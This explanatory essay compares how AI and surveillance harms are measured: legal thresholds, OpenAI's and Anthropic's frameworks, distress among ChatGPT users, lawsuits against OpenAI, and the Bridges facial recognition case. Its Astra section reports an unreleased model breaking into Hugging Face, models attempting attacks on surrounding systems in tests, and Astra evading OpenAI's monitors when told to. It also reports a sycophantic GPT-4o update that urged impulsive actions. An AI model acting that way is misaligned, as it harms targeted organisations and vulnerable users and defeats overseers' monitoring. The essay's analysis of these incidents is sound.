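OpenAI didn't explain which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Severity is a likely candidate, because the definition counts only casualties and dollars. If a foreign government used a model to swing an election, the main harm would be to citizens' control over their own government. Nobody could convert this group-level harm into a number of deaths without speculating at length about what the winner did next. Persuasion might also fail the measurability criterion, since researchers struggle to show how many votes any campaign changed.

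OpenAI brought manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. OpenAI probably restored manipulation because of European law. California's definition does not mention it, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names it as a risk that providers of the most capable models must assess. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, so a harm can qualify even if nobody dies.

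The document covers manipulation, the restored category, in much less detail than the others. It sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, and OpenAI estimates how severe and how probable the harm would be. Manipulation has no tiers, only a paragraph calling the approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing for it beforehand.

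This argument has some merit, because an influence operation needs accounts, audiences and money as well as a persuasive model, and a laboratory test of persuasion measures none of those. Monitoring can detect the operation itself, but only after people have been exposed to it, and it gives nobody a reason to hold back a release. Under the framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework has no tier for manipulation, so it is hard to see what pre-release finding about manipulation could put a model above that level.

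The same document also slightly misstates California's threshold. It gives "greater than 50 fatalities" as an example of severe harm, but SB 53 counts serious injuries too. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would exceed the legal threshold but not the one in OpenAI's example. This may be careless drafting, since the document adopts the law's definition elsewhere, but anyone using the example as a working rule would miss some of the risks the law covers.

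### Anthropic's five dimensions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for catastrophic risks. For less severe harms, the company published a different kind of framework in April 2025, *Our Approach to Understanding and Addressing AI Harms*. Assessors consider five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. For each, they consider factors such as how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and how practical it would be to prevent.

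Anthropic describes this as a "structured lens", and it has no scores, weights or limits. When the company considered letting Claude operate a computer, for example, it looked at the kinds of software involved. Access to banking sites could enable fraud, and access to messaging tools could enable phishing and influence operations. These risks call for different safeguards, and the company could work on both without deciding whether fraud was worse than manipulation.

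The five dimensions would cover most of what SB 53 leaves out. The rejected tenants suffer psychological, economic and societal harm, and the swung election harms society and voters' autonomy. An insult that causes no distress is harder to classify, because dignity is not a separate dimension.

Anthropic's framework doesn't require anyone to do anything. If fixing one harm makes another worse, or if a serious psychological harm is the only reason to delay a profitable release, the framework doesn't determine what to do. Outsiders can check at least some decisions against a threshold, but they can't tell whether Anthropic applied this framework consistently, because two assessors could look at the same five dimensions and reach opposite decisions without breaking a rule.

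OpenAI also assesses harms below its threshold. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the model handles conversations about self-harm and whether it encourages teenagers to rely on it emotionally. Poor results can lead to changes, but they don't trigger the framework's requirements for severe harm.

### What has to happen before release

Neither state law forbids a developer from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys the model. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer of that size must also publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what it does about them.

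The legal definition therefore decides what these documents must cover, while the company chooses the capability thresholds and the response. The company must then follow its own framework. If it promised not to release a certain kind of model and released one anyway, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, or up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) describes a ban in New York's original bill on deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have made the threshold help determine which models the public could use. The final law has no such ban, so the threshold mainly determines which risks companies have to write about.

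OpenAI's framework does restrict releases. Since nobody can count deaths before they happen, the company works backwards from severe harm. It imagines how a model could contribute to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, identifies the capability this would take, and tests for that capability. There are two levels:

- At the High level, a model could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release.
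- At the Critical level, a model could create a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified what they are.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Separately, it had stopped some training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that smaller training runs continued under tighter controls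 while the largest planned run stayed on hold.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and judged its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. In a test that gave models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, the previous model attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the model's work, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities.

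It released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. The threshold led to delays, stronger safeguards and restricted access. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends whether to treat the remaining risk as low enough, and the company's leadership decides, but OpenAI has not published a number for how small the chance of severe harm has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice", and this was still unclear after the Astra release.

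OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI announces the change, remains more protective than the other developer and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This would weaken the protection required at the severity threshold without changing the threshold itself.

### The case for a high bar

OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A safety team that handled rude replies and biological weapons under the same procedure would spend most of its time on rude replies, because there are so many more of them. The legislature gave another reason in SB 53's findings, which was to address the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies.

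A threshold also prevents good results elsewhere from offsetting a severe harm. In Canada's points system, harmless answers to other questions can dilute the score for a very high impact on people's rights or health. Under SB 53, a model that poses a risk of 51 deaths exceeds the threshold regardless of its merits, such as curing diseases or excellent privacy protection.

Deaths, injuries and dollar losses are also easier to measure. People who disagree about the value of dignity can agree on whether 51 people are in hospital. This advantage is smaller before release, when most of the duties apply, than after an incident. OpenAI measured Astra's ability to exploit software flaws. Using that result to predict hundreds of billions of dollars of damage requires assumptions about attackers, defenders and luck, which are no easier to check than an estimate of how many tenants a model would humiliate.

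### The case against it

A high threshold can direct effort away from the larger expected harm. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 2,000 people, and another contributes to one death a month in separate incidents. The first has an expected toll of 2 deaths a year and the second 12, but only the first could count as a catastrophic risk. It is defensible to give the first model priority on the grounds that a society copes much worse with 2,000 deaths at once, but that doesn't justify leaving the second model out altogether.

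Developers also learn about large incidents from small ones. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or losses close to $1 billion, yet it led OpenAI to stop training runs and rebuild its security. OpenAI did this on engineering judgement, not because any harm had reached a severity threshold. A company that waited for harm severe enough to meet its own definition would learn these lessons far too late.

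The 2025 revision of the framework dropped its Low and Medium levels, which no longer affected any decision, and so removed a source of earlier warnings. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that these levels had helped people think about how dangerous different models were. The objection is stronger for manipulation than for cybersecurity, where OpenAI still has plenty of tests below the High level. Manipulation has no levels at all, so models' ability to manipulate people could rise steadily for years without anyone having to record it.

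Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies that keep the thresholds high. Insurance contracts often treat related losses as one event, and SB 53 could likewise add up deaths and losses from a series of related incidents within a year. Legislators could also add thresholds for other kinds of harm, such as the number of people unlawfully refused housing or work because of a model. This is easier with an "or" rule than with a points system, because legislators would only have to agree on how many refusals are too many, not on how many equal a death. The count would still miss people who never found out why they were refused.

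## Psychological harm among chatbot users

Thresholds like California's are based on casualties and dollar losses, so a chatbot could distress a million people and still fall far below the threshold. But distress can be measured. OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of it, and health economists have units that put mental illness on the same scale as injury and death.

### What OpenAI counted

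OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for three kinds of warning sign. The Decoder calculated the head counts in the third column below by applying these rates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. ChatGPT now has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' Chinese news report *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The last column applies the same rates to this newer figure.

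| Sign | Share of weekly users | People in October 2025 | People at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column uses year-old rates, which may be out of date because both the users and the models have changed. OpenAI gave no new rates in its later posts on the subject, in February and May 2026. One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and together cover between 1.8 million and 4.4 million different people a week.

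OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, had outside clinicians review them, and flagged conversations that seemed to match. It warns that the signs are so rare that small changes in method can change the figures a lot. Suppose 500 users in a million show a sign. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users will flag 450 people correctly and about 500 by mistake. The measured rate would be 0.095%, when the true rate is 0.05%. OpenAI accepts some false positives in order to miss fewer real cases, but it published no error rates, so outsiders can't correct the estimates.

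### Signs and harms

These are counts of people who show these signs while using ChatGPT, and many of them would have been ill or suicidal without it. In a US government survey for 2023, 1.4% of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. If one of them shows signs of it while using ChatGPT, she is counted whether the conversation leaves her worse, unchanged or persuaded to call a friend. To count the harms ChatGPT causes, OpenAI would have to know how the same people would have fared without it or with a different version.

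The count can also miss harm. A man whose chatbot tells him for weeks that he has discovered a new physics may never write anything that looks like a symptom. Emotional attachment to a chatbot is slightly different because it involves the chatbot by definition, but the user might have been lonelier without it.

Hospital records are closer to a count of harms. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of such cases at one large medical centre, where 61% of the patients were having their first episode of psychosis. That makes it less likely that chatbots only aggravate illnesses that doctors already know about. But a first episode often follows months of milder symptoms, and someone whose thinking is already changing may talk to a chatbot more. Hospital records also omit people who never go to a hospital.

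### Per message, per user or per year

OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages and about 0.07% of weekly users. Both figures are correct, but the problem looks seven times rarer when counted by message. The two figures for suicide also measure different things. OpenAI found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of users, while its figure of 0.05% of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

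The share of users who show suicidal signs over a year is unknown. It could be anywhere from the weekly rate of 0.15%, if the same people show signs every week, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if they are different people every week. With 1.2 billion users, that is between 1.8 million and 94 million people.

Choosing a convenient unit is one form of the "risk hacking" that Gil Gasiola and colleagues warn about, and it can greatly change how large a risk appears. If a hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users who each hold ten conversations a week, and one conversation in 10 million ends with a user seriously harmed, then 100 conversations a week end that way.

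| Unit | Probability of a serious harm |
|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 in 10 million |
| One user over a year (520 conversations) | About 1 in 19,000 |
| All users over a year (52 billion conversations) | Practically certain, with about 5,200 cases expected |

On a risk matrix that multiplies likelihood by severity, each rated from 1 to 5, a harm with a severity of 4 scores 4 if its likelihood is rated 1 and 20 if it is rated 5. The product would probably launch with a score of 4 and be stopped with a score of 20, even though the assessors agree on every fact.

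The yearly probability of at least one case can barely change even when harm falls sharply. If the company prevents 99% of the harms, the expected number of cases falls from 5,200 a year to 52, but at least one is still practically certain, so the score is still 20. The expected number of cases is a better measure because it reflects the reduction. It also allows a fair comparison with benefits, provided the assessor counts those over the same users and the same year. A rate per conversation is good enough for comparing two versions of one chatbot that people use equally often. It misleads when an assessor compares a chatbot with a medicine that 10,000 people take, where a one-in-1,000 side effect means ten cases.

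### Health and wellbeing units

An expected number of cases still doesn't tell an assessor how a psychotic episode compares with a death. Health economists answer with the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost:

DALYs = years lost to early death + (cases × duration in years × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The quality-adjusted life year (QALY) reverses this scale and counts healthy years gained, so a year at a quality of 0.6 is worth 0.6 QALYs. A wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) is one point of life satisfaction on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year.

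The weights come from a survey of about 30,000 people in five countries and online, which Joshua Salomon and colleagues reported in *Common Values in Assessing Health Outcomes from Disease and Injury* (2012). The researchers briefly described two people and asked which was healthier. Two conditions got very different weights if nearly everyone chose the same person, and similar weights if opinion was split. The researchers also asked people to compare preventing deaths with preventing illnesses, and used the answers to place the weights on a scale from 0 to 1.

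QALY weights often come from a time trade-off, in which people imagine giving up years of life for full health. If someone thinks ten years with a condition are as good as six in full health, the condition's quality weight is 0.6. For WELLBYs, researchers instead ask people how satisfied they are with their lives and compare those who have a condition with those who don't.

Suppose an update to a chatbot causes the three harms below. The DALY column uses disability weights from Salomon and colleagues' 2015 revision, 0.778 for acute schizophrenia and 0.030 for mild anxiety. The WELLBY column uses invented falls in life satisfaction, 4 points for psychosis and half a point for anxiety, and assumes that the person would have rated each year lost to death 7 out of 10.

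| Harm | DALYs | WELLBYs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 psychotic episodes of three months | 389 | 2,000 |
| 4 deaths, each losing 50 years | 200 | 1,400 |
| 50,000 people mildly anxious for a month | 125 | 2,083 |

The first line, for example, is 2,000 × 0.25 × 0.778 = 389. In the DALY column, one death equals about 257 of these psychotic episodes, or 20,000 months of mild anxiety. Anxiety is the smallest of the three harms in DALYs and the largest in WELLBYs, so a team that fixed the biggest problem first would start with a different harm depending on the measure. The WELLBY figure for the deaths also depends on where death falls on the satisfaction scale. If a life at 2 out of 10 is no better than being dead, each lost year counts as 5 points instead of 7, and the deaths total 1,000 WELLBYs.

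### Whose answers set the weights

People who have a condition often rate it differently from people who imagine having it. In examples collected in *Whose Quality of Life?* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2003), the public rated quality of life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. For life with a colostomy, the public's rating was 0.80 and the patients' was 0.92. Patients may know better because they have adapted, or they may have lowered their expectations.

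For mental illness, the error may go the other way. In *Valuing Health*, Paul Dolan and Robert Metcalfe (2012) found that people would give up about 15% of their remaining years to avoid some difficulty in walking, and about the same to avoid moderate anxiety or depression. Yet in reports of life satisfaction, anxiety or depression was associated with a loss roughly ten times as large as that for difficulty in walking. People can stop noticing a limp more easily than depression. The factor of ten may be too high, because depressed people tend to judge everything more bleakly, including their lives as a whole. Still, an assessor who relies on the public's guesses will probably underrate the harms that a chatbot is most likely to cause.

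Even the wording of a condition's description can affect its weight. In the 2012 study, paralysis of the legs with treatment had a weight of 0.047, less than a third of the weight for mild depression. After the researchers rewrote the description, the weight was 0.296.

None of the three units measures dignity. A company that secretly reads a user's messages about her marriage wrongs her, but if she never finds out and her health and life satisfaction stay the same, the harm is measured as zero. Emotional dependence could even count as a benefit in WELLBYs if the user is content. A group-level harm, such as a generation of teenagers getting less practice at friendship, would be counted only if it eventually made individuals ill or unhappy.

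This gap affects safety measures too. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model keeps for a limited time about earlier signs of danger in a user's chats. If these notes prevent a suicide, the DALY total falls by decades, but the total leaves out the intrusion on everyone whose troubles the system records. OpenAI said in 2025 that, to protect users' privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. It was using judgement to weigh a risk of death against an intrusion.

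### Users who found support

Any assessment that totals the harms also needs to count the benefits. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) found that 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This finding relies on the recollections of 30 people, and there was no comparison group.

Randomised trials give better evidence, though about different products. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among users with depression, a much larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. Such comparisons tend to make a treatment look more effective than it is, because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. Staff also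 monitored the conversations for safety, so the trial shows that a supervised chatbot can help ill people but is weak evidence about a general chatbot that nobody supervises.

MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT itself with almost 1,000 people. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But the researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different topics, not to different amounts of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. Every group also had a chatbot, so the trial couldn't compare users with non-users. Neither trial therefore shows whether ChatGPT does more good than harm to its users' mental health.

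If someone knew the benefits, DALYs would make the comparison easy, perhaps too easy. The harmful update in the example caused 714 DALYs. Moderate depression has a disability weight of 0.396 and mild depression 0.145, so moving one person from moderate to mild for three months averts about 0.06 DALYs. If the update did that for 11,400 people, its benefits would equal its harms, even though four people died. This is because DALYs follow a compensatory rule, which lets gains to some people offset the deaths of others. A regulator might accept such a trade for a vaccine when there is no safer one. It is much harder to defend for a chatbot whose developer could remove the fault and keep most of the benefit.

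### What OpenAI did with GPT-4o

OpenAI's decisions were mostly of that kind, between one version of ChatGPT and another. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the default model, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the new version was too eager to please. OpenAI said that this went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and raised concerns about mental health and over-reliance. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a trial had liked it. User approval is a kind of common unit, but a bad one here because users approve of being told they are right.

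The company also had little idea of the scale of the problem. It checked people's chats for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The same article, which MIT Media Lab also carries, reports that after the findings about heavy users, safety researchers wanted to suggest breaks to people in marathon sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea stalled for months. Their criticism was fair, but a break reminder is a mild measure that is easy to implement and hardly needs the evidence that would justify withdrawing a model.

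In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it said gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. Many users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI updated GPT-5 that October. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o in difficult conversations found that it gave 39% fewer undesired responses on psychosis and other mental health problems, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time about which responses were undesired.

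OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that newer models had improved and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that 0.1% was probably hundreds of thousands of people, some of them strongly attached to the model. A similar share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning.

OpenAI has not published a calculation in DALYs, WELLBYs, money or any other common unit for these decisions. It scores each kind of conversation separately by the share of responses that meet its guidelines, and the safety tests in its May 2026 post work similarly. These scores measure the chatbot's behaviour, not what happened to the user, and they don't account for severity. If a model makes 90 clumsy replies and 10 dangerous ones, and an update removes 65 of the clumsy ones, the failure rate falls by 65% but every dangerous reply remains. A common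 unit would have helped most when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August 2025 and had to weigh the distress of people who missed the model against the risk to people it might harm. Even rough estimates of both would have shown what the decision depended on.

### The states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of hiding serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children. The alleged harms vary widely. According to PPC Land, they include suicide, mass shootings, financial fraud and cognitive decline, and the attorney general adds addiction and the collection of children's data.

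Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people towards suicide or violence. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, and some also want limits on self-improving AI, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI reports in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that a court has combined several private suits over mental health into one proceeding in California.

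OpenAI replied to the eight states that it has built protections for teenagers, who spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. A low average doesn't rule out heavy use by a minority. If 95% of teenagers spent five minutes a day and the other 5% spent three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes. The lawsuits are mainly about heavy users like these.

The states don't have to rank the harms, because their consumer protection claims depend on whether OpenAI deceived people or treated them unfairly. The penalties do express all the harms in dollars, but the total is based on the number of violations. Florida asks for up to $10,000 per violation, whether the deception wasted an afternoon or led to a death. The total therefore depends heavily on what counts as one violation. If each misleading advertisement counts and there were 100 of them, OpenAI could owe at most $1 million.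 If each of a million users in Florida counts, the maximum is $10 billion.

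## Live facial recognition: whether small intrusions on many people add up

In 2020, three judges in London considered a Cardiff man's complaint that the police had scanned his face along with those of thousands of other people. The judges thought each scan was a negligible intrusion, and that it did not become more serious because many other people were scanned too. They reached this view using the proportionality test, which has no scores or weights. By contrast, the maximum penalty in Florida's case against OpenAI is a sum of money multiplied by the number of violations.

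### Edward Bridges and the cameras

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with photographs of people the police want to find. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes how the Welsh system worked:

1. The police compiled a watchlist, mainly from photographs taken in custody.
2. A camera, often on a van, filmed the street. Software picked out each face and turned its features into a set of numbers.
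3. The software compared these numbers with the watchlist and gave each possible match a similarity score.
4. If a score passed a set threshold, an officer compared the two pictures and decided whether colleagues should approach the person.
5. If no score passed it, the system deleted the face data at once.

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was present on two of those occasions. In December 2017 the police ran the system from a van on a Cardiff shopping street for eight hours, with watchlists covering 919 people. It produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, which led to two arrests. In March 2018 Bridges was protesting outside a defence industry exhibition, where the system made one correct match and the police arrested nobody. He was not on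 a watchlist, and no officer spoke to him on either day.

He lost in the lower court and appealed on five grounds.

| Ground | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No adequate legal framework | Won | Officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where |
| Disproportionate interference with private life | Lost | The effect on Bridges was negligible |
| Inadequate data protection assessment | Won | It assumed that the scans did not infringe the right to private life |
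| Missing policy document | Lost | The law requiring one came into force after both events |
| Breach of the equality duty | Won | The police had not properly checked the software for bias |

### The proportionality test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A public body may interfere with it only if the interference is lawful and necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. British courts ask four questions:

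1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
3. Would a less intrusive measure have served the aim well enough?
4. Considering all this and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

A measure has to pass all four questions, and a court can reject it on any of the first three without weighing unlike harms against each other. For example, if ordinary patrols would have found the same suspects, the cameras would fail the third question however little they intruded. Only the fourth question involves an overall balance, and it was the only one Bridges disputed.

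The lower court had found the balance fair because the police used the cameras openly to look for particular people, for a limited time and in a small area. Nobody was wrongly arrested. Bridges argued that the judges had weighed the benefits to the public against the effect on him alone, and should have counted the effect on everyone who walked past.

The Court of Appeal disagreed. It said the effect on each of the others was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". The judges wrote that balancing "is an exercise which calls for judgement", not "a question of simple multiplication".

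The remark is narrower than it sounds. The judges did not need to decide whether the scanning was proportionate, because they had already found it unlawful on the first ground. Bridges had also complained about what the police did to him on two particular days, and the judges accepted that it may be right to count the effect on every person if someone instead challenges a general policy or law.

### Whether tiny harms add up

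Scanning someone's neighbour doesn't make her own scan any worse for her, but Bridges was asking about the total harm. Half a million scans would do no harm if each did none, but the courts accepted that even a momentary scan interferes with private life. If each scan does some harm and the harms add up, enough scans will outweigh any fixed benefit. The judges said that balancing the harms against the benefits calls for judgement, but they needed a reason why harms this small don't add up, and that isn't one.

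Derek Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it is a mistake to ignore tiny effects. He imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, with each victim connected to a machine. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. After all thousand have pressed, every victim is in severe pain, and the torturers have together done as much harm as if each had tortured one victim alone. Parfit concludes that we should ask whether an act belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

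The tiny effects of Parfit's torturers all fall on the same victims, whereas the police in Cardiff scan thousands of different shoppers. His argument therefore better fits a commuter who passes a camera twice on each of 250 working days and so is scanned 500 times a year. A court that reviews one deployment at a time will never consider all 500 scans together. Even then, the scans may not accumulate as the torturers' effects do, because the police delete each one.

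The risk of a mistake does add up. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in 2025, or about 1 in 250,000. At that rate, the commuter has a 1 in 500 chance of a false alert each year, and a million such commuters would have about 2,000 a year in total. Multiplying is uncontroversial here because it only counts how many people the system would wrongly flag.

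Other philosophers agree with the judges that small burdens don't always add up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes Jones, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many millions are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his. In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Frances Kamm considers a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's sore throat. She argues that the sore throat should not decide whom we save.

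In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve proposes a rule that allows some claims to be added up. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. He tests this by asking whether a person could permissibly put her own claim first. She may save her own leg instead of a stranger's life, but she may not let the stranger die to cure her own sore throat. Many lost legs can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of sore throats can.

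Under this rule, the scans would not count at all against a rape that the cameras prevented, but they might count against a theft. The watchlists on the Cardiff shopping street included everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area, including theft, and a shopper's interest in not being scanned is not trivial compared with a shop's interest in recovering a stolen shirt. If the two interests are that close, those of thousands of shoppers can together outweigh the shop's. Voorhoeve's rule therefore supports the judges' conclusion for serious crimes, but the judges did not limit their remark about multiplication to those crimes.

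His rule also has a weakness when the same choice recurs. Suppose a town of 1,000 people must choose every week between sparing one resident an hour's wrongful detention and sparing each of the others a ten-second delay. Ten seconds is trivial compared with an hour, so under his rule the town prevents the detention every time. If each resident's turn comes once in 1,000 weeks, everyone avoids an hour in detention but has 999 delays, which total about two and three-quarter hours. If the delays are even half as bad per minute as detention, everyone ends up worse off than if the town had prevented the delays instead.

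The fourth question of the proportionality test is also lopsided if "the individual" means only the person who sued. A small gain in safety for 300,000 people then counts 300,000 times, as part of the community's interests, while a small loss of privacy for the same people counts once. A consistent method would add up both the gains and the losses across everyone, or compare the strongest individual claim on each side. The strongest claim against the cameras probably belongs to someone the police wrongly stop.

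### A harm to public life

The worst effect of mass scanning may be a group-level harm rather than a sum of individual intrusions. Suppose 10,000 people plan to join a protest and 500 stay at home because of the cameras. Each of the 500 loses only an afternoon's marching. But the protest is smaller, and the most nervous groups may be missing, so politicians and the public get a false picture of who objects. This also affects people who never went near a camera.

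The harm from live facial recognition doesn't grow in proportion to the number of scans. Someone who wants to visit a clinic or a union meeting unobserved can take another street to avoid one camera van, but not if there are cameras at every station. The last few cameras may therefore do far more damage than the first few, although each scan is identical.

In *Burning Bridges*, Monika Zalnieriute criticises the judges for underplaying the burden on protest and democratic participation. She argues that the ruling legitimises the spread of surveillance even though Bridges won. The judges declined to consider hypothetical future uses. But Bridges had dropped his claims about free expression and assembly in the lower court, so the judges had little reason to rule on protest.

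Some evidence suggests that people change their behaviour when they are monitored. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events that the police monitored with facial recognition. Survey answers are a poor guide to behaviour, and a better study would compare attendance at similar events with and without facial recognition cameras. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) measured actual behaviour and found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell after the 2013 revelations about US surveillance. But that surveillance was secret and online, and police vans with signs announcing facial recognition may affect people differently.

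Courts are badly placed to deal with the loss of a freer public life, because a claimant under the European Convention on Human Rights has to be a victim and no single person suffers that loss. Legislators can act without a victim, and the EU's AI Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people.

### Unequal errors and the equality duty

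British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. Bridges only had to prove that the police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased.

The police relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. For women, 82% of alerts were false, compared with 66% for men, although many of the false alerts for women involved two people on the watchlist with very generic features. White northern Europeans accounted for 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones, and the officer concluded that he had seen no bias.

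About 205 false alerts were for white northern Europeans and 3 were for everyone else, but the judges saw that these figures leave out everyone who walked past without triggering an alert. If 100,000 people passed the cameras and 1% of them belonged to other groups, the false alert rate was 0.3% for those groups and 0.2% for white northern Europeans. If 5% did, the rates were 0.06% and 0.2%, so white northern Europeans had the higher rate. The system was designed to delete the data to protect privacy, so nobody could find out which was right, and discrimination became harder to detect.

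The manufacturer would not release details of the faces it had used to train the software, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges thought this understandable but said it did not excuse the police from their own duty. They also rejected the argument that having an officer check every match was a sufficient safeguard, because people make mistakes too, especially when identifying strangers. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) stresses that there was no clear evidence of bias in this software.

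Testing with volunteers avoids the problem of deleted data. For the *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory tested software used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At a threshold of 0.6 or higher, he found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups, but false alerts are so rare at those settings that a test could easily miss a difference. At lower thresholds, Black people had more false alerts, so an officer who lowers the threshold to catch more suspects may also make the errors less equal.

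Results from the street are harder to interpret. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the Met's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If the share was 13.5%, as in London's population, the chance of eight or more out of ten would be about 1 in 260,000. If it was half, the chance would be about 1 in 18.

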